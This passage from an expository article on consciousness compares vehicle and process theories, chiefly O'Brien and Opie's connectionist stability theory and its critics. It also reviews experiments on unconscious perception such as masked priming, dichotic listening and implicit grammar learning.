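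Higher-order theorists differ over how much the higher-order monitoring state contributes to an experience. On "sparse" versions, the visual representation supplies the content of the experience, and the higher-order state only tracks something like the representation's reliability. On "rich" versions, the higher-order state determines the whole experience. Peripheral vision, for example, can seem more detailed than signals from the edge of the visual field justify. One proposal is that a higher-order state misrepresents those signals as better than they are, and that the person experiences what the higher-order state represents.

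Fleming's own model is sparse, with a higher layer that estimates how precise the perceptual representations are. In simulations it produces activity that looks like ignition, but Fleming attributes this to large prediction errors (mismatches between predicted and actual input), not to broadcasting. A sudden, brain-wide burst of activity would therefore not be enough to confirm Dehaene's view that the burst broadcasts information.

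### Stable patterns that nobody experiences

Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez wrote a commentary on O'Brien and Opie's 1999 article, a year before Cleeremans and his co-authors published the map. Like O'Brien and Opie, they were connectionists and thought that classicism gives a poor account of unconscious knowledge, but they argued that stability is at most a necessary condition for consciousness.

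They offer the retina as a counterexample to the claim that a stable pattern of activity is sufficient for experience. Stable patterns occur across the retina's light receptors, yet we seem unable to become directly aware of them. We see a room or a page instead. If every stable pattern in the nervous system is an experience, the patterns on the retina should be experiences too.

Cleeremans and Jiménez also objected to the special status that O'Brien and Opie give to stable patterns. In connectionist models, one module can start work before the module that feeds it has settled, so unstable patterns influence behaviour, and Cleeremans and Jiménez see no reason to deny that these patterns represent things. O'Brien and Opie reply that computer simulations make this look more plausible than it is. A simulated unit has an exact activation value at every time step, but a real neuron has a firing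 rate only over a stretch of time, so on their view a real network has no determinate pattern until it settles. This is a reason to doubt that unsettled activity represents anything explicitly, but it does not show that such activity has no effects. O'Brien and Opie accept elsewhere that a network can influence later processing before it settles.

O'Brien and Opie suggested that much of experience lies outside attention. This is plausible for the pressure of a chair, which most people notice as soon as someone mentions it. Cleeremans and Jiménez object that this suggestion replaces one problem with another, since the vehicle theory of consciousness now needs a process theory of attention.

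The psychologist Max Coltheart develops the complaint with a story about a trainspotter who has just identified a train when she notices a plane. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, if the network that recognised the train is still in its stable state, she is conscious of both the train and the plane, though she is attending only to the plane. They suggest that attention brings in extra networks, whose stable patterns enrich the experience of whatever she attends to. Coltheart asks why these networks couldn't enrich her experience of both objects at once. If the answer is that they can serve only one stable pattern at a time, he thinks the theory has become a process theory. He also sees no difference between O'Brien and Opie's unattended experiences and what everyone else calls unconscious representations.

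The charge of collapse is overstated. O'Brien and Opie already have a process account of access, and they can have one of attention too, as long as they don't claim that either process makes a content conscious. They would then say that attending to the plane changes what the trainspotter can do with it and adds to her experience of it, but that her experience of the train never depended on attention. Coltheart makes a stronger objection in asking how anyone could tell whether she has an unattended experience of the train or none at all.

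The retina is a harder case than the train, because attention never reveals the pattern of activity on it. To defend the idea that people experience the edges and boundaries that early vision detects, O'Brien and Opie quote the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who says that our awareness of such things is fleeting but "easily intensified with a shift of attention". But a person who tries to attend to the activity of their retinal receptors ends up attending to the page again.

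O'Brien and Opie answer that it is "simply an article of faith" to exclude the retina, or even the spinal cord, as a site of experience. If many separate parts of the brain each contribute to experience, they say, it is hard to justify drawing a line anywhere in the central nervous system. Researchers also know too little about how the brain fixes the contents of its representations to rule out retinal patterns. So perhaps the retina contributes something to the experience of the page that people don't recognise as coming from the retina. This position is consistent, but O'Brien and Opie have no evidence apart from their own theory that the retinal patterns are experiences.

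Cleeremans and Jiménez hold that a stable pattern is only potentially available to consciousness. Whether it becomes conscious may depend on its stability and strength, how well it coheres with activity elsewhere, its internal structure, and whether some other structure has access to it. They are especially interested in knowing something *as* knowledge, which they think abstract thought requires. To know something in this way, the system has to take its own patterns to be representations. The proposal resembles higher-order theories, and Cleeremans later developed one.

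O'Brien and Opie reply that such proposals amount to asking them to replace a vehicle theory with a process theory. They accept that connectionists could build a process theory, but they decline to adopt one because of the argument they had published two years earlier.

### The dilemma

O'Brien and Opie (1997) argue that a process theorist has to explain consciousness by what vehicles actually do, because it isn't enough for them to be available. They conclude that, on such a theory, experiences are made up of effects.

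Block's word "poised" expresses the availability view, as does Chalmers's remark that his theory requires only "potential cerebral celebrity". Dennett's theory requires actual celebrity. On his account, contents are conscious if they hold on to the brain's resources long enough to affect memory, the control of behaviour and so on. He compares this to a Hall of Fame, where election is a formality because the members are already famous.

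O'Brien and Opie think Dennett is more consistent. Whether a vehicle will have widespread effects depends on what happens next, including new stimuli and the demands of the person's current task. Almost any vehicle in the brain could quickly become influential in the right circumstances. In that sense almost all of them are poised, so being poised can't separate the conscious ones from the rest.

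The second step in O'Brien and Opie's argument starts from Dennett's claim that the reactions to pain "compose" the property that a person seems to find by introspection. Most people would say instead that the pain comes first and causes the reactions. Cognitive scientists must therefore either "give up the idea that conscious states are causes", which O'Brien and Opie consider highly counterintuitive, or give up process theories. For most of them, giving up process theories would mean giving up on a computational explanation of consciousness altogether. Dennett takes the first option, and says that a good theory of consciousness shouldn't be expected to make comfortable reading. The philosopher John Searle keeps the intuition that conscious states are causes and rejects the computational approach. O'Brien and Opie offer a vehicle theory as a way to keep both the intuition and the computational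 approach.

Neither step is as secure as they suggest. The first conflates being able to acquire a power with already having it. Anyone in a town might become its mayor, but only the current mayor can sign the town's contracts, and she can do so even on a day when she signs none. Similarly, a preconscious content could enter the workspace, while a content that has already ignited can go straight to speech or planning. The two already differ physically, whatever happens next. The woman in the kitchen may therefore experience the hum without ever using the information, if it has ignited her workspace.

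O'Brien and Opie could say that broadcasting is something the vehicle does, so a workspace theorist has accepted their first step. This seems right, but it weakens their second step. If an experience consists in the broadcast of a content, it is an effect of earlier sensory processing but can still cause later events, such as a report or a decision. A workspace theorist has to deny only that the experience causes its own broadcast, and few people have any intuition about whether it does.

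Dennett has to give up more causal explanations, because his theory counts more of what follows as part of the experience. An actor's fame, for example, consists in many people knowing who he is. It can get him a table at a full restaurant, but it can't cause those people to know who he is. Similarly, if a toothache consists partly in the urge to hold one's jaw, it may still cause a call to the dentist on Monday, but it can't cause that urge. "I wanted to hold my jaw because it hurt" would then be true only in the way that "he is famous because everybody knows him" is true. A defender of the theory can accept this, but it departs significantly from how people think about pain.

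Dennett's view is close enough to workspace theory that he has joined its proponents. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, Dennett (2000) agreed with Dehaene and Lionel Naccache that researchers were converging on a version of the neuronal workspace, and set out to restate it in his own terms. He still compared consciousness to fame, as a matter of actual influence over time rather than a momentary condition or a mere disposition. This makes it hard to say exactly when a content became conscious, which Dennett accepts because he rejects the idea of a finish line in the brain. He later argued in *Why and how does consciousness seem the way it seems* that the brain does not convert its signals a second time into a special medium of consciousness.

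O'Brien and Opie's alternative allows experiences to be causes in the ordinary sense, since a stable pattern exists before its effects. But it doesn't guarantee that experiences have any effects that matter to the person. In another commentary on the 1999 article, Dennett and Chris Westbury asked whether a stable pattern that played no discernible role in guiding behaviour would still be part of someone's experience, and if so, why. O'Brien and Opie have to say that it would. Their theory therefore allows for experiences that make no difference, even though they defend it as the only one that does justice to the intuition that experience makes a difference.

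## When a theory resists classification

O'Brien and Opie can claim the advantages of a vehicle theory only if their theory is one. Several commentators on their 1999 article thought it was not, and a few suspected that no theory could be. These critics thought that the supposedly intrinsic properties of a vehicle, such as being explicit or stable, depend on what the rest of the system does with it. If they are right, every theory in this classification is a process theory of some kind.

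### Does explicitness depend on use?

O'Brien and Opie single out stable patterns because they think nothing else in a connectionist network represents information explicitly. They call information explicit when each item has its own physically discrete carrier, such as a sentence on a page. Connection weights don't meet this condition because the same weights store many patterns at once.

The philosopher Hugh Clapin argued in his commentary that this contrast between patterns and weights rests on facts about processing. His argument runs as follows:

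1. By the usual standard, connection weights are explicit too. O'Brien and Opie start from a definition that Dennett gave in 1982, which asks for a physically structured object, in a functionally relevant place, that belongs to a system of representation. A network's weights are such an object. They lie between its input and output units, they are one of many possible settings, and the network reads them whenever an input arrives.
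2. Weights do not lose this status by storing many things at once. Every stretch of the groove in an orchestral record carries the sound of all the instruments, yet the record represents the music explicitly.
3. The most plausible remaining difference is usability. Many parts of a system can pick up a pattern of activation, whereas the knowledge in the weights is hard to move anywhere else.
4. Usability depends on how the system works. If some system could read its weights more easily than its activation patterns, its weights would be the explicit representations, and O'Brien and Opie would have to call their contents conscious.
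5. Whether a content is conscious therefore depends on which processes can make use of it, so the theory is a process theory.

O'Brien and Opie reject the comparison with the record. They argue that a representation is explicit only if the physical resources that carry it are separate from those that carry other items, and weights don't meet this requirement. They admit that Dennett never stated the requirement, although all his examples of explicit representation (sentences, maps and diagrams) meet it, and they feel no obligation to follow him in every detail.

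Clapin had tried to preempt this reply by arguing that activation patterns can also represent two things at once. He imagined a network with two groups of input units, one for each of two items, and a middle layer that represents both items with a single pattern. O'Brien and Opie answer that the two inputs have combined to produce a third pattern. What a pattern represents, they say, depends on its position among all the patterns the trained network can produce, and each pattern has only one position.

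This answer is too quick. Suppose the two inputs are numbers, a and b, and the middle layer has two units with activations of a + b and a − b. For inputs of 3 and 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Another network can recover a as half their sum, (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and b as half their difference, (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The pattern has only one position, but each unit carries information about both numbers, and this sort of sharing is O'Brien and Opie's reason for calling weights nonexplicit. They could reply that the pattern has a single content, the pair (3, 1), but they would then need to explain why the pair is one content and not two. The natural explanation would depend on whether other networks use the numbers separately, which is Clapin's point again.

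In their deeper reply, O'Brien and Opie suggest that patterns represent things by sharing their structure. For example, NETtalk, a network that turns text into speech sounds, has 80 hidden units between its input and output. The relations among the possible patterns across these units mirror the relations among the letter-to-sound correspondences of English, much as distances on a street plan mirror distances in a town. Many philosophers hold instead that a brain state represents a ball, say, because of its causal connections with balls. O'Brien and Opie concede that on this view they could not even formulate their theory as a vehicle theory, because content would depend on relations outside the vehicle.

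O'Brien and Opie offer this only as a direction for research, and it helps them less than it seems to. A dot on a street plan represents the station because of where it lies among the other dots. Similarly, a pattern of activation represents something because of its place among other patterns that the network's weights would allow it to produce but that are not present at the moment. The content may then be intrinsic to the trained network, but not to the pattern. Dan Lloyd, whose own theory also identified conscious states with activation patterns, advised O'Brien and Opie to avoid the problem by separating consciousness from representation. An experience would then be just a complex state of the brain, whether or not it carried information about the world.

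Clapin mentions that O'Brien and Opie could also avoid the problem by dropping the word "explicit" and saying that whatever really distinguishes activation patterns from weights also distinguishes conscious from unconscious knowledge. Stability is the obvious candidate, at least for distinguishing settled patterns from everything else in a network.

### Is stability intrinsic?

O'Brien and Opie count a network as stable when its neurons fire simultaneously at a constant rate. Dennett and Chris Westbury call this definition arbitrary in their commentary. They point out that a network may repeat a complicated cycle, and another network that samples it in the right place and at the right frequency will receive a perfectly steady signal.

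Dennett and Westbury conclude that stability is "as much a function of the sampler as of the sampled". The network of two units that cycles through its four states illustrates this. If the units take turns to update, the network passes through (+1, +1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) and (+1, −1) before repeating. An observer who looks at every step sees continual change, while one who looks at every fourth step always sees the same state. Dennett and Westbury add that a sampling network may also sort its inputs into categories, and so treat varying activity as constant.

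The example doesn't establish quite that much. A strobe light can make a spinning fan look motionless, but the fan is still spinning. Likewise, a cycling network is unstable in O'Brien and Opie's sense even if its activity appears constant when another network samples it. They apply this definition strictly when they suggest that the networks controlling breathing produce no experience because they settle into repeating cycles and so never achieve stable activation. If the sampling network itself settles into a constant pattern, O'Brien and Opie can say that the experience occurs in that network.

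In their published reply, O'Brien and Opie argue that a network can't finish its own processing until its inputs are stable enough, and that the objection has no force until someone explains how networks could communicate otherwise. This supports the claim that stability is useful, but Dennett and Westbury had questioned whether it is intrinsic.

It is harder to say how stable a pattern must be. In their commentary, Thomas and Atkinson ask what a pattern has to be stable enough *for*. If the answer is "for another process to use", the theory is part vehicle theory and part process theory. If it is "to be conscious", the theory is circular. O'Brien and Opie's point about firing rates gives them a better answer, which is that a pattern must last long enough for its neurons to have definite rates. This standard can be stated without referring to use or consciousness.

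But a firing rate also depends on the period over which one counts. Suppose a neuron repeats the same sequence every 40 milliseconds, with two spikes (electrical pulses) in the first half and none in the second. Counted over 40 milliseconds, its rate is always 50 spikes per second. Counted over 20 milliseconds, its rate alternates between 100 and 0, so whether the neuron is steady depends on the period chosen. O'Brien and Opie say that a satisfactory account of stability will depend on the computational significance of the timing of spikes. That presumably includes how long the receiving neurons take to add up their inputs, in which case stability would again depend on Dennett and Westbury's sampler. A vehicle theorist could keep stability intrinsic by fixing the period, but would then need a reason for choosing 40 milliseconds over 20.

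Dennett and Westbury have a related objection to O'Brien and Opie's claim that two experiences coincide because their vehicles are simultaneous. They think coincidence depends on whether the larger system detects simultaneity, or at least fails to register a mismatch. Suppose the patterns for a flash and a click stabilize 30 milliseconds apart, and the person judges the flash and click to be simultaneous. A vehicle theorist could accept that a further process produces this judgment and still say that each experience is conscious because of its own stable pattern. The objection therefore threatens O'Brien and Opie's account of how experience is organized in time more than their account of why anything is conscious.

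### Vehicles that matter to processes

The psychologists Gezinus Wolters and Hans Phaf argue that the vehicle/process distinction is not useful if the two kinds of factor almost always occur together. They think that many theories are hybrids, including O'Brien and Opie's. As a network relaxes, it selects the state that best satisfies the constraints in its connections, which looks like a process that privileges some representations over others. Wolters and Phaf borrow O'Brien and Opie's own description of Baars's theory to argue that the nature of the vehicles is secondary to relaxation into a stable state.

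O'Brien and Opie reply that the product of a process need not be a process. Neurons and whole brains need biochemical processes to create and maintain them, but they are physical objects with their own structures. This reply seems right. A thought experiment shows that the two readings of the theory differ. Suppose an experimenter uses fine electrodes to force a network's neurons to fire in exactly the pattern they would otherwise have settled into. The network then has a stable pattern but has not relaxed into it. On the vehicle theory the experience still occurs, while on Wolters and Phaf's paraphrase it does not. The distinction between vehicle and process theories is about what the system does with a vehicle, so a vehicle theory can have events as its vehicles. A pattern of firing can therefore be a vehicle even though it happens over time and is a process in everyday language.

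The philosopher Jennifer Church had a different doubt, about what makes a pattern of activation a discrete object. She could not tell whether its neurons must encode nothing else, whether they must be next to each other, or whether a unique pattern of firing is enough. She noted that unconscious knowledge also consists in particular states of particular neurons. O'Brien and Opie answer her, as they answered Clapin, that explicit representations must not share their physical resources. They also accuse her of confusing potentially explicit information with potentially active information. The information in a network's weights is active every time the network receives an input, but it is not explicit.

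Church ends by suggesting that stability may be what really matters to the theory, perhaps because only stable events can have stable causal roles. In that case, the causal role might be what makes a pattern conscious. O'Brien and Opie had argued in a note to their article that theorists who think this way have the order backwards, because consciousness comes first and is responsible for the effects. On their account, theorists mistake the effects for consciousness itself because the two nearly always occur together.

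Van Gulick (1999), in *Vehicles, processes, and neo-classical revival*, turns Church's suggestion into a general argument. He says the differences between representations that are worth mentioning are probably those that affect the roles they can play and how they can interact. Any interesting vehicle theory will therefore also be a process theory, so there is no need to choose between the two.

This argument confuses a property's being intrinsic with its being irrelevant to everything else. A key's shape matters because it opens a lock, but the key has the same shape in a drawer. Whether it is the key to number 12 depends on the door, and changes if the owner replaces the lock. A vehicle theorist can choose stability because of what it makes possible and still hold that a pattern is conscious in virtue of its stability rather than its effects. Van Gulick's argument does, however, add force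 to Dennett and Westbury's question about stable patterns that play no role in behaviour.

### Could a classicist hold a vehicle theory?

O'Brien and Opie claim that only connectionists can construct a vehicle theory. They argue that classicists need many unconscious symbols, and since all symbols are explicit, being explicit can't be what makes some of them conscious. Van Gulick replies that this only stops classicists from using the distinction between explicit and nonexplicit representation, and that they could still appeal to differences among types of symbol. He adds that symbols need not be strings of digits and could even be large, integrated structures built from stable patterns of activation, in which case a theorist could be both a classicist and a connectionist.

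Thomas and Atkinson made much the same objection. They suggested that a conscious symbol structure might have all its variables filled in, like "the ball is in the road", while an unconscious one has gaps, like "the ball is in the …". They conceded that connectionism seems better suited to such differences of degree, but saw nothing in classicism that rules them out.

O'Brien and Opie answer that computer scientists and psychologists distinguish types of symbol by their computational roles. Their example is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Whether a sequence of marks is an instruction or data depends only on how the head responds to it. A classicist who says consciousness depends on a symbol's type therefore has a process theory.

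This works well for instructions and data, but less clearly for gaps, because the complete and incomplete sentences consist of different marks. Still, a blank counts as a gap, rather than just an empty space, only if the system's rules require a word there. A classicist could also choose a property that has no role in the rules, and say that symbols are conscious when the machine stores them at a high voltage. That would be a vehicle theory, but classicism gives no reason to believe it. So O'Brien and Opie are wrong that classicists can't formulate a vehicle theory, though they may be right that classicists have no good one.

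### From intrinsic properties to implementation

In 1999 Atkinson and Thomas proposed a continuum on which an emphasis on implementation marked a vehicle theory. In their 2000 review with Cleeremans, they explained why they doubted that anyone could hold a pure vehicle theory, at the far end of that continuum. Such a theory, in their view, must appeal to an intrinsic property of representations that is completely unrelated to processing. The properties theorists had proposed, such as stability, activation above a threshold and overall levels of firing, appeared to matter only because they affect what the system computes next.

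This standard is stricter than it needs to be, since a key's shape is intrinsic even though it is related to locks. But the three authors took the difficulty seriously enough to offer a new account of the distinction. On this account, vehicle theorists give more weight to the nature of the computing system. Process theorists are more neutral about it, which encourages the belief that any system performing the right computations would be conscious.

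The new account replaces one contrast with another. Whether a property is intrinsic or relational is a question about whether a vehicle would keep it if its connections changed. Whether implementation matters is a question about which physical systems could have the property. A theorist can combine either answer to one question with either answer to the other:

| | Many kinds of physical system would do | Only a particular kind of physical system would do |
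|---|---|---|
| The property is intrinsic to the vehicle | Activation above a threshold | Quantum events in protein structures inside neurons |
| The property depends on relations | Broadcast through a global workspace | Feedback that must pass through one type of receptor |

The simplest theory that the two readings classify differently is that a representation is conscious when its activation exceeds some threshold. A neuron could meet this condition by firing fast enough, and an electronic component by holding enough charge. Each would meet it whatever the rest of the system did with it, so on the intrinsic reading this is a vehicle theory. But the condition doesn't depend on what the component is made of, so on the implementation reading the theory belongs towards the process end.

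No theory on the map is in the bottom right corner, but one is easy to construct. Lamme's entry in a comparison of theories by Mudrik and colleagues mentions that feedback in the visual system may selectively activate NMDA receptors, which respond to a chemical messenger in the brain. On a theory that required these receptors for consciousness, only certain relations would count, and only when a certain molecule carried them.

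Confusing the two contrasts leads to mistakes about which thought experiment tests a theory. Imagining silicon in place of neurons tests whether implementation matters, but it doesn't show whether a theory is a vehicle theory in O'Brien and Opie's sense, because the silicon might have the property that the theory requires. O'Brien and Opie care about the physical structure of the network, but not about its neurochemistry. They accept that an artificial network with all the relevant intrinsic properties would have the same experiences as its neural counterpart, though they don't commit themselves on whether a network of electronic chips could have those properties.

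### Verdicts on three kinds of theory

Integrated information theory, recurrent processing theory and the hybrids are hard to classify, for different reasons. The table shows where they fall on each reading, with two easier cases for comparison.

| Theory | Intrinsic or relational? | Implementation or computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Vehicle | Nearer process |
| O'Brien and Opie | Vehicle, if stability is intrinsic | Nearer vehicle |
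| Integrated information theory | Vehicle, if the vehicle is the whole system that has the experience | Vehicle |
| Recurrent processing theory | Process, unless the vehicle is the whole loop | Process, if the loop matters only for its function |
| High-quality representation plus higher-order representation | Mixed | Depends on what "quality" means |

#### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, who had earlier proposed the dynamic core hypothesis with Edelman, also originated integrated information theory. Its proponents begin with experience instead of the brain. They hold that every experience exists for itself, is specific, unified and definite, and has a structure. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have corresponding properties. They conclude that an experience is a cause-effect structure, which is roughly the complete set of ways in which a system's parts,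 in their present state, constrain what the system could have been doing just before and could do next.

The theory's proponents supplied Mudrik and colleagues with a table of its commitments. In the entry for its key computational feature, they began with "None" and added that an experience is "not a computation, a function, or a process". Two systems could therefore compute the same function but differ in experience because their parts affect each other differently. On the implementation reading, this makes the theory a very clear example of a vehicle theory.

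On the intrinsic reading, whether this is a vehicle theory depends on what we count as the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle is the whole system that has the experience, which the theory's proponents call the main complex. Its causal structure is intrinsic to it, and cutting it off from the muscles would not change the experience if the cut left that structure unchanged. But if the vehicle is the activity of one small group of neurons within the complex, the theory fails the test, because cutting those neurons off from the rest would change the structure, and so the experience, even if they kept firing exactly as before.

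Integrated information theory is unusual in allowing silent neurons to contribute to experience. According to its proponents, the neural basis of consciousness is a dense lattice of units in a state of causal "readiness", whether or not they are active. Two patches of cortex could both be completely silent for different reasons. In one, the neurons could respond to each other but happen not to be firing. In the other, a drug prevents them from responding at all. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, neither patch supports experience, because nothing is firing. The dynamic core theory gives the same result, because there is no signalling. On integrated information theory, the silent but ready patch may support an experience that the drugged patch cannot.

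This conflicts with Thomas and Atkinson's suggestion, in their 1999 commentary, that a vehicle theorist could ignore inactive units but a process theorist should count them. Their reason for counting them was that in a pattern such as 10010, the zeroes carry as much information as the ones. Integrated information theorists count inactive units but deny that experience is a process. They also hardly use the notion of a vehicle, because they think the contents of experience are fixed by the shape of the causal structure rather than by what some state represents. Lloyd similarly advised O'Brien and Opie to treat experience as a complex state and leave representation aside. Integrated information theory is therefore best classified on the map as "non-specialized vehicle", with a note that its proponents reject the map's premise that consciousness is information processing.

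#### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme distinguishes two stages in vision. Signals first sweep forward through the visual system, extracting features such as shape, colour and motion, and detecting faces and objects. This forward sweep can trigger actions, but Lamme holds that all of it is unconscious. Signals then pass back and forth between visual areas, allowing units that represent separate features to interact and organize those features into a coherent scene.

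Lamme thinks this exchange between visual areas is enough for experience, whether or not the rest of the brain uses the result. That suggests a vehicle theory, but the classification depends on what we count as the vehicle. If the vehicle is the activity in a single area, the theory is a process theory, because cutting the feedback between areas would make the content of that activity unconscious even if the area kept firing just as before. We could instead treat the whole loop as the vehicle, which would make this a vehicle theory because the signals between areas would be intrinsic to the loop.

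The same move would turn almost any process theory into a vehicle theory. If the whole workspace were one vehicle, broadcasting would be intrinsic to it, and Dehaene's theory would become a vehicle theory. To prevent this, we have to decide what the vehicle is before asking what is intrinsic to it. A vehicle is defined as the state that carries a piece of information, which suggests choosing the smallest state that carries the content in question. If activity in one visual area already represents the colour red, the feedback that makes the red conscious happens to that vehicle, and recurrent processing theory belongs with the non-specialized process theories. Thomas and Atkinson raised a version of this difficulty. They pointed out that a process theorist can group units together because they take part in the same process, but a vehicle theorist needs some other way to draw the boundary.

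On the implementation reading, the theory's classification depends largely on how strictly Lamme requires recurrence. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps can be unrolled into a chain of ten layers that computes the same result while only passing signals forward. If perceptual organization is what matters, this chain could have the experience too, and the theory is clearly a process theory. The theory moves towards the vehicle end if physical recurrence is essential, since the chain then could not have the experience. Lamme's entry in Mudrik and colleagues' table describes the theory as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. It adds that the functions "happen to be" mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains, which favours classifying it as a process theory.

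#### Hybrids

A hybrid theory may require both that a vehicle have some intrinsic property and that the system do something with the vehicle. Cleeremans's later higher-order theory combines these requirements, much as his earlier list of factors with Jiménez did. In the simplest theory of this kind, a content is conscious only if its vehicle is of high enough quality and the system also represents that vehicle to itself.

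On this theory, the content stops being conscious in both thought experiments used to sort theories. The first disconnects the vehicle from the higher-order representation, and a pure vehicle theorist would say the content is still conscious. The second replaces the vehicle with a weak, unstable state that somehow plays the same role, and a pure process theorist would say the content is still conscious. The theory is therefore neither a pure vehicle theory nor a pure process theory, and classifying it as either would hide half of what it requires.

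Many theories that mention both factors are not hybrids in this sense, however. In Dehaene's theory, a signal's strength only makes it more likely to ignite the workspace. If a weak signal ignited the workspace with the help of attention, its content would be just as conscious. A theory is a hybrid only if it treats the vehicle's property as a condition for consciousness in its own right, rather than as something that helps to bring about the process consciousness requires.

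A third possibility is that vehicles and processes explain different things. In what Mudrik and colleagues call joint-determination versions of higher-order theory, visual and higher-order areas both contribute to consciousness. A theorist might say that the higher-order state determines whether there is an experience of the dot, while the visual state helps determine what that experience is like. This would be a process theory of why a content is conscious, with room for a vehicle theory of why seeing red differs from seeing green. The map has no separate place for the question of why experiences differ.

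On the implementation reading, the classification of a hybrid theory depends on what its proponents mean by quality. If they mean strength and stability, the theory may belong near the process end even though half of it concerns vehicles, because those properties could occur in many materials, as could a higher-order representation. The theory would move toward the vehicle end if high quality required something that only living neurons have.

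Wolters and Phaf report that O'Brien and Opie acknowledged that vehicle and process could be combined but dismissed the combination as unparsimonious. One condition is simpler than two, but that favors the vehicle theory only if it fits the facts equally well. It would fit them less well if people turned out to have stable patterns of neural activity without corresponding experiences.

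## Testing the two kinds of theory on human perception

Supporters of each kind of theory expect to find cases that would refute the other. A vehicle theory like O'Brien and Opie's fails if the brain explicitly represents something that the person doesn't experience. A process theory based on access fails if someone experiences something that is unavailable for report, reasoning and the control of action.

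Psychologists have mostly looked for dissociations, cases in which the brain represents or uses information without the person experiencing it. They usually ask people what they experienced, but someone who says "I saw nothing" may have had an experience too faint or brief to mention. Experience without access is even harder to demonstrate, because anyone who describes an experience has accessed it.

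Prior assumptions therefore affect how researchers interpret the results. The map of theories from 2000 includes nicknames for two extreme positions. "Commander Data" theories, named after the *Star Trek* android who can describe his internal states in uncanny detail, assume that people can introspect any knowledge that their behaviour expresses. "Zombie" theories, named after the imaginary beings that process information without any experience, assume that all cognition is unconscious in itself and only sometimes becomes available to consciousness. Suppose a man insists that he saw nothing, but presses the correct one of two keys in 70 out of 100 trials. A Data theorist will suspect that his report left something out, while a Zombie theorist will believe the report and conclude that he didn't need consciousness to choose the key.

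O'Brien and Opie are suspicious of dissociation studies, which puts them near the Data end, but they accept that connection weights store a vast amount of unconscious information. They deny only that unconscious information takes the form of stable patterns, so evidence of unconscious processing doesn't automatically count against them.

### Words in the unattended ear

In dichotic listening experiments, people hear a different recording in each ear. Lackner and Garrett (1972) asked people to attend to one ear and paraphrase ambiguous sentences, while the other ear received a context that favoured one meaning. In a made-up example, one ear might hear "they met by the bank" and the other something about a river. The context strongly influenced the paraphrases, yet nobody noticed the ambiguity, and nobody could afterwards report anything systematic about the other recording. MacKay (1973) had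 people repeat the attended sentences word for word, and played just one or two disambiguating words to the other ear, with silence the rest of the time. He also found a strong bias towards the meaning those words favoured.

An unattended word can affect a paraphrase in this way only if the brain has processed its meaning. But Holender argued in a 1986 review that Lackner and Garrett's task could not have kept listeners' attention on one ear. MacKay controlled attention better, but an isolated word in a silent channel can attract attention. O'Brien and Opie report that the effect disappeared in three later studies with tighter control. The listeners' reports are also weak evidence, because they came after the experiment and people can recognize items that they fail to recall. Richard Corteen, who had helped develop the method, wrote in 1986 that he had never been sure that his participants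 lacked "some momentary awareness" of the critical words.

O'Brien and Opie conclude that brief shifts of attention caused the whole effect, and the failed replications make this plausible. But dichotic listening is a poor test of their theory, because the theory could have been consistent with successful replications too. Since they think that much of experience lies outside attention, they could have said that listeners heard the other recording all along and forgot it.

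### Masked words

In visual masking, an experimenter flashes a word and quickly replaces it with a pattern that makes the word hard or impossible to see. Marcel (1983) shortened the interval between word and mask until each participant had difficulty deciding whether there had been a word. He then shortened it by another 5 to 10 milliseconds and asked which of two visible words was more like the hidden one in meaning or appearance. Participants chose correctly more often than chance. Some said they felt silly judging a word they had not seen, and had picked the answer that "felt right".

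Holender objected that the hidden words may have been easier to see in the main experiment than in the trials that set the threshold. This had happened in an earlier study with pictures, because participants' eyes had adapted to brighter light by the time of the main trials. Another study had found that when the threshold was set more reliably, people were no better at judging a word's meaning than at judging whether it was there.

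The psychologist Donelson Dulany added that a threshold is a statistical average, so a stimulus slightly below it will sometimes be visible. This alone could explain a small effect. If people see the hidden word in 10% of trials and guess at random between two answers in the rest, they will be right in 10% + ½ × 90% = 55% of trials, which is above the 50% expected by chance.

O'Brien and Opie also have an explanation that accepts unconscious priming, in which a hidden stimulus (the prime) affects the response to a later one. They suggest that the prime starts a network relaxing, but the next stimulus arrives before the network settles. If the two stimuli are related, the network is already close to the right pattern and settles sooner. In the four-unit network, for instance, the first flip can determine which of two patterns the network settles into. A prime that caused only that flip would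 affect the outcome without producing a stable pattern, so their theory implies priming without any experience of the prime.

Later experiments further challenged this explanation. In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues flashed a masked number for 43 milliseconds, then showed a visible number and asked whether it was larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5, although in separate tests they could not reliably detect it. Brain recordings showed that the hidden number had begun to activate the motor cortex on the side that controlled the response assigned to that number. Naccache and Dehaene later found that numbers participants had never seen as visible targets also produced priming when hidden, so the priming did not depend entirely on practised responses to particular numbers.

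To explain these results, O'Brien and Opie would have to say that activity passed from visual areas to motor areas without settling into a stable pattern anywhere on the way. They could say this, but the more processing the brain can do without stable patterns, the weaker their claim that networks need such patterns to communicate usefully.

The argument about awareness has also continued despite better visibility tests. In 2017 David Shanks described a statistical problem in studies that test everyone's ability to see the primes and then look for priming among the people who scored at chance. Visibility scores are noisy, so some of these people scored low through bad luck and would do better on a second test. A group that looks unaware may therefore include people who can sometimes see the primes.

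Evidence of priming without masks comes from people with unilateral neglect, who ignore the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe. Berti and Rizzolatti (1992) found that pictures shown on the left, which these patients did not notice, sped up their responses to pictures on the right from the same category, even when the two pictures looked different. In their commentary on the 1999 article, Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà argued that the neglected picture must have produced a pattern of activation representing its meaning, since connectionist models explain such priming by the overlap between two patterns.

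O'Brien and Opie reply that the damage may prevent networks from settling, or may leave an experience that the patient can't report. Either is possible, but together they make the theory very hard to refute. If a patient shows no sign of awareness, a defender can deny that there was a stable pattern or, if someone finds one, say that the patient had an experience and failed to report it.

### Learning a grammar

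In Reber's 1967 experiment on implicit learning, people memorized strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, had generated them. They could later judge better than chance whether new strings followed the rules, but they could not state the rules. Reber inferred that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

In 1994 Shanks and St. John proposed two conditions for accepting such a conclusion. The test of awareness must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, and it must cover the information people actually use. For example, someone who has noticed that "TV" often occurs in the training strings can use it to judge new ones, yet would fail a test that requires describing the whole grammar.

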